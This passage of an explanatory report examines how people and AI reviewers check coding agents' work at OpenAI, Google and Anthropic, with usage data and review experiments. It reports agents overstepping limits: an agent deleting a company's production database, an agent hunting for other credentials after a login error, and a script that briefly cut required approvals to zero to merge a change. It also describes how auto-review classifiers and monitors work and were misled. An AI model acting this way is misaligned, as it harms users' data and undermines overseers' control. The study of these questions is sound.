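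People also control the release. Someone has to create the release branch, the version of the code that will go out to users, and someone has to approve a smoke test, a quick check that the app's main functions work. Because the team doesn't release every merged change immediately, a person who reads the code after the merge may still find a fault before users do.

Automated checks did some of the work a human reviewer would otherwise do. The team divided the app's code into layers and allowed each layer to depend only on certain others. Linters, programs that check code against fixed rules, block changes that break this structure. They also enforce naming conventions and limits on file size, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

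The team adds rules as it discovers mistakes. In one of Lopopolo's examples, an engineer learns from an alert that a network call has no time limit. The engineer asks Codex to add one and to write in the project's documentation that every network call needs one. Agents can then check later changes against that rule, so reviewers don't have to repeat the comment. However, someone has to notice the problem first, and in this case nobody did until it set off an alert.

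Skipping human review also created extra work for the engineers, who for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". They later gave much of this work to background agents, which look for code that breaks the project's principles and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Even with the cleanup, Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. That estimate can't be checked because nobody built a second version by hand.

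The team let few checks block a merge because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a new app whose faults mostly inconvenience colleagues, but it would be a bad rule for a change that deletes customers' data, because the deletion may be impossible to reverse. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and structure. He told Latent Space that starting with an empty repository also helped.

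The project fits only part of Brockman's guidance. The engineers are accountable for the product, but no person has to check the code against any standard before it is merged. Lopopolo also says he can't have "deep code level opinions" about the work, which is hard to reconcile with authors understanding what they submit. The two differ mostly in scope, since Brockman was addressing the whole company and this was an experiment that had begun about five months earlier. They would conflict if OpenAI applied both the guidance and the experiment's method to ordinary products. The advertising product that OpenAI described in November also had no human-written code, but people may have reviewed that code before it was merged.

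### OpenAI's AI reviewer

An AI model reviews every pull request at OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). The model can search the whole repository and run code. In the paper's tests, a model with this access found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

Trębacz and colleagues designed the reviewer to comment only when a comment is likely to be worth the reader's time. They express the value of a comment as:

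P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later repairs, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the reviewer is 60% sure of a fault, commenting saves 20 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 6). If it is only 20% sure, commenting loses 10 minutes (12 − 10 − 12), so the reviewer should not comment. One in five of those unreported suspicions would be a real fault. Trębacz and colleagues accepted missing these faults because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A review without comments therefore does not prove that the code is sound.

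The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. The comments on Codex's code may have been wrong more often, or the people submitting that code may have been less able to judge them. In a separate test, the reviewer found a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in Codex's code. That test used only faults that people had identified, so it can't measure how many faults both people and the model miss.

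The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same faults in both roles. Venkat Venkataramani, OpenAI's vice president of applied infrastructure engineering, told Every that he wants many successive checks, each of which catches some faults. Three checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 0.8% if they missed faults independently, but 20% if they all missed the same ones. Adding more agents based on the same model may therefore help less than adding a different kind of check.

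People may also trust the reviewer too much. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that some had begun to treat its approval as a sign that code was safe. Its comments can also be hard to judge. Trębacz once thought a comment was wrong and needed an hour to discover that it was right. If OpenAI's engineers spend two to three minutes on a review, as reported in February, they can't often check comments that thoroughly.

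*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's weekly number of pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. It also explains how a team can give the Codex reviewer knowledge that the code doesn't contain. For example, renaming a message may look harmless but break another program that waits for the old name. In OpenAI's main test, the reviewer found 98% of such problems with the team's written rules and 58% without them.

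Srikanth tells customers to treat Codex as "an additional reviewer" and to let tests and required approvals decide whether a change can merge. Lopopolo's team gave its reviewing agents a larger role.

### Google's three approvals

Google's review rules, which date from before coding agents, require three kinds of approval:

- Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable.
- An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Each folder has owners, who may be senior engineers or other experts on that code.
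- Someone with "readability" in the programming language confirms that the code follows Google's style and good practice. Engineers earn this status through training in that language.

One reviewer often gives all three approvals. Authors can also meet the ownership and readability requirements themselves if they have the right status. A team leader changing the team's own code may therefore need approval from just one colleague, while an intern making the same change also needs approval from an owner and from someone with readability. In either case, someone other than the author must confirm that the code is correct.

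These rules do not specify whether the author of an agent's change is the agent or the engineer who assigned the task, though the requirement for "another engineer" suggests that Google would need a second person.

In code review, Google puts more weight on whether others can understand the code than on finding faults, because they will have to read and maintain it for years. A reviewer's questions also help spread knowledge among colleagues. If the author has to ask an agent to explain the change, the reviewer learns less from the conversation, and the author may also be hearing the explanation for the first time.

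Google's reviewers should usually approve a change once it clearly improves the overall health of the code, even if the code isn't perfect, according to gu-log's (2026) article on the company's public guide for reviewers. Google archived the public copy of the guide in November 2025, so it no longer receives updates, but Google's engineers may still follow it. Approving imperfect changes prevents endless arguments over details. It may work less well when agents submit many more changes, because small flaws that reviewers let through can accumulate, as they did for Lopopolo's team.

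Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* that integration tests, which check whether separate parts of a system work together, typically start when the author sends a change to a reviewer. A failed test blocks the change until someone resolves the problem.

The review rules apply only until a change enters the codebase. They don't cover gradual release, a separate safeguard in which a small share of users gets the new code first. This can limit the harm from faults that reviewers miss.

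### How Google uses AI in review

Google has added AI to several stages of this process. When an integration test fails, a tool called Auto-Diagnose reads the logs and posts a likely cause beside the code under review. The median failed test produces about 2,800 lines of logs, and developers had complained about having to search them. Ziftci and colleagues had three experts check the tool's diagnoses of 71 failures, and the experts judged 64 correct. In the other seven cases, crashes had prevented the system from saving the necessary logs.

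Auto-Diagnose explains why a test failed but cannot approve the code change. Since May 2025, it has run on more than 91,000 changes, usually posting its findings within a minute. It is one of 370 tools that post comments in Google's review system, so human reviewers were already working with a lot of automation.

Another Google tool drafts a fix when a reviewer leaves a comment. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), a paper on a similar system at Meta, Google's reviewers must approve the draft before the author sees it. This gives reviewers extra code to check. At Meta, reviews took longer when reviewers saw the AI's fixes, and the company solved this by hiding the fixes from reviewers by default. Google had reported how often people accepted its fixes, but not how the tool affected review time.

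Google's papers on code migrations describe checks on AI-written code in more detail. A migration makes the same kind of change in many places, such as replacing one number format with another throughout a product. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a system that checked its changes automatically, with different checks for different migrations. People still had much to do, because it was often unclear which code needed changing.

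In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), Ziftci, Kim and colleagues report on three developers who completed 39 migrations in a year. A model generated 74% of the 595 code changes they submitted, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. The 74% covers a single migration project, so it isn't comparable to Pichai's 75%, which covers all of Google's new code.

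Pichai didn't name the migration that he said agents and engineers had finished six times faster, but it may be a later project described in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that agents made it 6.4 to 8 times faster to move AI models from TensorFlow, an older Google framework for building such models, to Google's newer framework, JAX.

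In Nikolov and colleagues' system, a planner agent breaks the migration into steps, usually of no more than a few hundred new lines, and sets a condition that each step has to meet. A second agent passes the steps to a coder agent in manageable groups. The coder writes the code, builds it, runs any tests and fixes what fails. When it reports that it is done, the system automatically prompts it to compare its work with the task. This check almost eliminated skipped steps, which had been common. An AI judge also uses a checklist to score code that has no tests.

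Most of these checks would miss some faults. For example, one small constant defaults to 0.001 in the old framework and 0.00001 in the new one. If an agent leaves out the constant when translating the code, the new code will run but may produce different results. The coder could compare its work with the task and still miss this, because every requested part would be there. The system therefore gives the coder written instructions that include such differences.

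People are involved mainly before the agents write the code. An engineer supervised the preparation of instructions based on completed migrations, paying particular attention to differences between the frameworks. People can also inspect the planner's list of steps. Venkataramani expects a similar shift at OpenAI, where engineers would review prompts, and later plans, instead of lines of code. A person can read a plan much faster than the code, but may not notice from the plan that a constant is missing.

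### One change under three procedures

Every mentions a common fault in AI-written internal apps that shows how the procedures differ. An employee might ask an agent to make a sales dashboard "live", and the agent might make it refresh every five seconds even though the sales data updates only once a day. A dashboard left open for 24 hours would send 17,280 requests for the same numbers and slow the system for everyone else. The code does what the employee asked and passes its tests.

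| Step | Google's published rules | OpenAI's data analysis tool | OpenAI's product with no hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task | Person required | Person required | Person required |
| Test the change | Automatic, and a failure blocks the change | The author, with help from Codex | Agents test and repair it |
| AI review | Automated tools add comments | A Codex bot reviews it | Agents review it until they are satisfied |
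| Human review before the merge | Person required: a second engineer | Person required: someone looks at every change | Optional |
| Approval by an owner and for readability | Person required, unless the author qualifies | Not described | Not required |
| Merge | Person required: the author, assuming the author is human | Not described | An agent often does it |
| Release | Outside the review rules | Not described | Person required: someone prepares the release and approves a smoke test |

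Under Google's rules, the owner of the dashboard's code would have a good chance of noticing the fault, because owners are likely to know how often the data changes. The human reviewer on OpenAI's data analysis team might notice it for the same reason. On Lopopolo's team, the reviewing agents could find it if the repository contained the data's update schedule. If it didn't, the fault would probably remain until someone read the code after the merge or noticed the extra load.

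The smoke test would be unlikely to help, since the dashboard appears to work. It also covers many changes at once. In January, Lopopolo's engineers were each producing five to ten pull requests a day, and by February the team had seven engineers. At that rate, if they released the app once a week, each smoke test would cover 175 to 350 pull requests.

### Commands that agents run directly

None of these review procedures would have covered the command that deleted PocketOS's database. Google's rules apply to changes in its codebase, and the company does not appear to have published an equivalent account of how it controls the commands its engineers' agents run. OpenAI (2026) did describe its internal controls, in a post called *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published two weeks after the deletion.

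OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in a sandbox, which they can't turn off. Codex can contact approved internet addresses but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Some commands that only read information from running systems don't need approval, while rules can block particular dangerous commands or require approval for them. OpenAI also logs the agents' requests, actions and approvals, and an AI system analyses the unusual cases for the security team.

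The approval often comes from another agent. In the version of Codex that OpenAI sells, the user approves commands by default, but OpenAI itself uses auto-review, which Brockman had announced the evening before the deletion. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, compared with the 720 times it would have asked under manual approval.

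Asking so rarely is safe only if the reviewing agent recognizes dangerous commands. It refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted, including irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review is no guarantee and that testers had misled it into approving commands. Manual approval has weaknesses too. They found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program without asking.

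These controls, like Cursor's Auto-review, would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS command, since Railway would probably have been an unfamiliar address and nobody had asked for a deletion. OpenAI's protection for credentials would have helped less, because it keeps Codex's own login details in the computer's secure storage but doesn't remove other tokens that an employee has left in a file. The company's post doesn't mention production databases or whether a person has to approve deleting one.

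Agents at OpenAI do work on systems that employees depend on. According to Every, one agent investigated a failed data export while the researcher who needed the data and the engineer on call were asleep, and it had delivered the data by morning. Every doesn't specify which commands the agent ran or who, if anyone, approved them. Lopopolo's team also has Codex respond to alerts about its product.

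Tang would like the infrastructure itself to have a final safeguard that could block an unsafe action even if the action had passed every earlier check. She imagines a system intelligent enough to judge the action as a human operator would, but for now this is only an idea.

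## Usage data and surveys on how closely people check agents

Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reduced how often their agents stop to ask for permission. Anthropic has published detailed figures showing that people nearly always approved Claude Code's requests.

### Permission prompts

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Users may have become less careful in between, but the agent may also have made fewer requests worth refusing.

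A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive person will accept 97 of them. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. That comparison is suggestive at best, because people often reject a safe plan when they want something different.

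Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, but even in the second case they add up to about a quarter of all users. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with the prompts switched off, and the 97% covers only the commands that still produce a prompt.

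Developers can easily get into the habit of skimming approval prompts when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each prompt for ten seconds would take about 17 minutes a day, or nearly three hours for every dangerous command caught. That time is well spent if the command would have deleted a production database. But the other 999 commands are harmless, so after a few weeks a glance seems to be enough, and the dangerous prompt gets only a glance too. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

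People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

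The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users gradually adjusting the product to their preferences. Stepping in works only if the person can act before the damage is done, and the call that deleted PocketOS's volume took nine seconds.

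### Letting another model decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most approval decisions instead of the user. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, which gets the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

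Anthropic tried the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 cases (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

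One action auto mode is meant to block closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. In Anthropic's example, an agent gets a login error partway through a task and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic adapted the example from its own incident log and published the post about a month before the PocketOS deletion. But auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, and PocketOS was running Anthropic's model in Cursor.

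Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. This is some evidence that auto mode is no worse than the manual approval it replaced. However, users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, since business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests.

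The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions won't make them safe, but notes that the classifier in Anthropic's experiment let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Pull requests in public projects

Researchers can study code review using public GitHub records. Much of their work relies on AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Its first version contained 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by 22 June 2025. Li and colleagues compared 7,122 of these, all from popular projects, with 6,628 pull requests by people in the same projects.

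| Author | Share merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 3.9 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 hours |

Projects turned away a lot of agents' work in 2025, though later figures show a higher share of it being merged. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 489 Python projects up to November 2025 and found that 77% of 9,428 agent pull requests had been merged. The share was 90% for Codex but only 38% for Devin. The overall figure is higher than Li and colleagues' partly because Li and colleagues included pull requests that were still open, which lowers the share merged, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues left them out.

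Li and colleagues raise the possibility that the median of 18 minutes for Codex reflects careless review. The time could also be short because developers may ask Codex for a change, read it in Codex, and only then open the pull request, so that most of the checking comes before the measured time starts. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev doesn't separate agents working on their own from agents that a person directed. Copilot's time, by contrast, includes some of the time it spends writing code, because it opens the pull request before it has finished.

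Rejections aren't a reliable sign of close reading either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research in which most rejected agent pull requests had failed their tests, duplicated other work or been abandoned by reviewers, and most closed without a comment on any line of code. Revisions are a better sign, since someone who changes code has presumably looked at it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier finding that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, nearly half of them only after human revision.

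Comparing merge rates across projects can also be misleading. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers, networks and databases, where a bad merge could do the kind of damage PocketOS suffered. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests from agents that didn't identify themselves, against 78.9% of those from people. But within the same project, the agents' rate was four percentage points lower than people's. Agents seem to have been more common in projects that merge nearly everything.

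### How many pull requests nobody reviews

Estimates of how much agent-written code goes unreviewed vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviews for another 23%, leaving 16% with any visible human participation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also draws on AIDev, but reports that only 1,249 of 11,048 agent pull requests (11%) had no comment from a person. Its sample is limited to more popular projects, and it probably counts any remark in the discussion, while Duma and colleagues looked for reviews.

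Two other groups collected their own records from GitHub. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues followed projects over time for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). For *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield studied open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, with at least 54,000 merged pull requests in every quarter.

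| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agent-written or AI-assisted | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, to June 2025 | No recorded review by anyone | 58% | 75% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No recorded review by a person | 70% | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged without human review | About 14% | About 14% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Merged without a formal review by another person | About 28% | About 20% |

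The last column ranges from 14% to 75%, but this spread has little to do with agents. Most of it must come from which projects each group chose and what it counted as a review. For example, Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read every line before merging it. By that definition, most human-written pull requests get no human review either, so a headline saying that most AI-written ones get none can be accurate but misleading.

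Comparisons within one study are safer, and there the gap between agents' and people's pull requests is mostly small. But Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Counting all comments as human review would therefore overstate how much people evaluate the work.

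The trend over time is disputed. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen to the level for human-written pull requests. That would mean people trusted agents at first and then became more careful. But they also cite a study that followed individual reviewers and found that approvals rose and comments fell as the reviewers got used to agents. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, the developer who gave the agent its task was the only person to examine 40% of agent pull requests. Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

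Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be doing as much work as before, though. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so the same number of comments spread over that code would bring the rate down to about 35%. Either way, each line gets less attention. Review was rarest for the 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter. In the latest data, fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review.

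None of this can be applied directly to OpenAI or Google. Many public projects are run by volunteers who have no obligation to review changes, while Google's rules require a second engineer for almost every change. AIDev also covers particular products at a particular time. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in the commonly used subset, and Claude Code wrote only 459. The agents of 2026 are also far more capable than those of mid-2025.

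### What an approval meant at one company

Bashi AI, a small London company, has published a rare inside account of a private codebase. Its technical lead, Adam Manji, had the transcripts of many of the agents' sessions as well as GitHub's records. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that all 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October, apart from automatic updates, had passed their tests and been approved from an account other than the author's, so an auditor would have found no fault in the record.

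For 71 of those merges, or 27%, the only valid approval had come from a coding agent using Manji's account. That agent had usually reviewed the change first, and it often submitted its approval through a script that checked that the tests had passed. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 merges a person had decided to approve.

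The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers. One told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the engineers rated their agreement at 3 and 4 out of 5. "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," one explained. Both said review had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. Twice, one of them approved a change on condition that somebody fix a wrong figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and both changes were merged without the fix.

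The agents could also switch off the rule, because they had the lead's administrator rights. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Like the PocketOS token, the account allowed far more than the job needed. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

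Bashi AI is one company with three engineers, and it relied on agents more than most. But any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same gap between its records and what its employees did, and few would have the transcripts to find it.

### Agent working time at OpenAI

Even people who want to check everything have limited time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the people had worked.

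The unit is running time, so an agent that waits an hour for a test to finish may add an hour to the total while producing nothing to read. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates an average of 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents started. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of the company's daily Codex users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June.

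At the average rate, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents would have just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. That could be enough to read a summary and look at a result, but not to follow the steps the agent took. It is also far too little to approve commands one by one, which helps explain why OpenAI gave most approvals to another agent.

At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so people there haven't stopped paying attention. But interventions are a poor measure of checking. A researcher may supply a missing file name without having read any code, and a task may have had no interventions because it went perfectly or because nobody was watching. OpenAI doesn't report how much time its researchers spend reading what the agents produce.

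Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks show that some staff at both companies don't closely follow AI-written work. They don't show how common this is, because Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their case for testing whether staff understand such work.

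### What developers say in surveys

The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites figures from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, showing that 84% of developers use AI tools but only 29% trust them. These figures don't establish that most developers check AI-written code carefully, because a person can distrust a tool and still accept its work when a deadline is near. Claude Code's users accept 97% of its prompts, though they may well say they don't trust it fully. Developers may also overstate how much they check, since few people like to admit that they submitted code they hadn't read.

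In *Poll*, Herb Sutter, a well-known C++ programmer, asked whether people had seen an AI agent do harm or had heard about it directly from someone who had seen it. He had been hearing reports of such damage, and wrote the poll after Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion began to circulate. His examples of harm include deleting production data, escaping from a sandbox, and acting after being told to take no action.

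The poll is a reasonable way to identify kinds of failure, but its percentages can't show how often agents cause harm. It is anonymous and open to anyone who finds it, and people who have seen or heard of a failure have more reason to answer. Because secondhand accounts count, one deleted database could produce ten votes if ten colleagues heard about it. Like the press reports of accidents, the poll also doesn't record how often agents worked without trouble.

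## Experiments on how well reviewers find faults

Records of approvals and comments can't show how many faults reviewers miss, because nobody has a full list of the faults. Researchers get around this by planting faults in code, collecting faults that developers later had to fix, or asking experts to judge the result.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Automated tests check only what somebody thought to test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and 265 had passed its automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change.

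The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore used 68% rather than 100% as the baseline for scoring the agents. Even so, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

Only some of the rejected AI-written changes failed to solve the problem or damaged other code, which are the faults a reviewer should catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The human-written changes that the maintainers turned down had mostly come close, too. On average, the maintainers judged the human-written changes to be 90% of the way to something they would merge.

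The main weakness is that each agent had one attempt, whereas a human author normally gets comments and tries again. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so current agents would probably do better than the figure indicates.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's tests often check for one particular solution, so they can fail a different one that works. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 tasks. At least in this set of tasks, the tests wrongly passed far more solutions than they wrongly failed.

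### The share of planted faults that people find

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline for code that people wrote. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers, with an average of about 11 years of programming experience, review the programs. In the reviews done without AI help, the developers found a median of 50% of the problems in a program.

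Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated passages, would make the code harder to maintain, and only a minority made the program behave incorrectly. The programs were also short enough for any experienced developer to understand without special knowledge. So 50% is a reasonable starting estimate for reviewers in general, but it doesn't measure how often they catch serious faults in a large product.

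Reviewers are more likely to find a type of fault when they are asked to look for it. In *Less is More* (2022), another baseline from before coding agents, 150 participants reviewed code with two planted security flaws. Those told to look for security problems were significantly more likely to find them. Some of the others may have stopped after finding one flaw because they assumed there was only one, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this.

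People who direct an AI model seem to have the same blind spot. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers programmed with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

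Fourteen sessions are too few for a reliable percentage, and these participants were checking code they had just requested, not a colleague's pull request. Still, the two studies suggest that a team worried about data loss could easily improve its reviews by asking reviewers to check every change for commands that delete data, instead of asking only whether the change looks good.

### Larger and more complicated changes

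Reviewers pay less attention to the later files in a change. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two unrelated bugs in a five-file change and varied the order of the files. The 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, according to *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). This is another baseline for human-written code, and five files is a small change for a coding agent.

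Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 public projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any one file would get a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, adding ten files cuts the odds by about 60%.

The effect on bugs was smaller and less consistent. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th place. Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. The three researchers suggest that a tiny change may give reviewers too little context. Since this wasn't an experiment, another explanation could be that people make tiny changes to code that is already causing trouble. A later fix may also address a problem that no reviewer could have seen at the time.

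How well reviewers find faults depends on the code's complexity as well as its length. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The participants judged a single suggestion that they could accept with one click, which is easier to approve without careful checking than a whole pull request.

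Together, these results give some reason to split an agent's work into medium-sized pieces, but none to split it as finely as possible.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Developers say they are more cautious about approving AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61% wanted more evidence before approving it. If they still had doubts about a change, 44% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had.

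Experiments that change only whether code is labeled as AI-assisted find much smaller effects. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly assigned each description a line stating whether the author had used AI. This line made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left.

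Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a "Principal" engineer than when it was attributed to a beginner. This could matter for agents' work, because reviewers may rate agent-written code more highly when a senior employee submits it.

Some of the engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Butler and colleagues don't report what share of the bugs the engineers found. It is also unclear how many noticed the AI label, though those who saw it were more likely to mention AI in their feedback. Nearly all of these engineers use AI to write code, so people who rarely use it might react differently.

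In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent more time on the labelled passages, up to 60% more on a complicated one. However, their eyes moved in jumps of the same size, which suggests that they read these passages no more closely, although many had said they were being more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to measure who found them.

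Singh and colleagues did measure whether people made the right decision, and the label had no statistically supported effect. Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarize older, smaller studies with more mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted code less often if it supposedly came from a machine. In another, with 28 students, those who knew a language model had written the code checked it harder and repaired it better. Marking code as AI-written may still be useful for tracing it later, but a company shouldn't count on the label to make reviewers catch more faults.

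### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

Tufano and colleagues also tested what happens when a reviewer begins with an AI's review. Each developer was to review one program alone, one with comments from ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and one with comments that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers had written the last set themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

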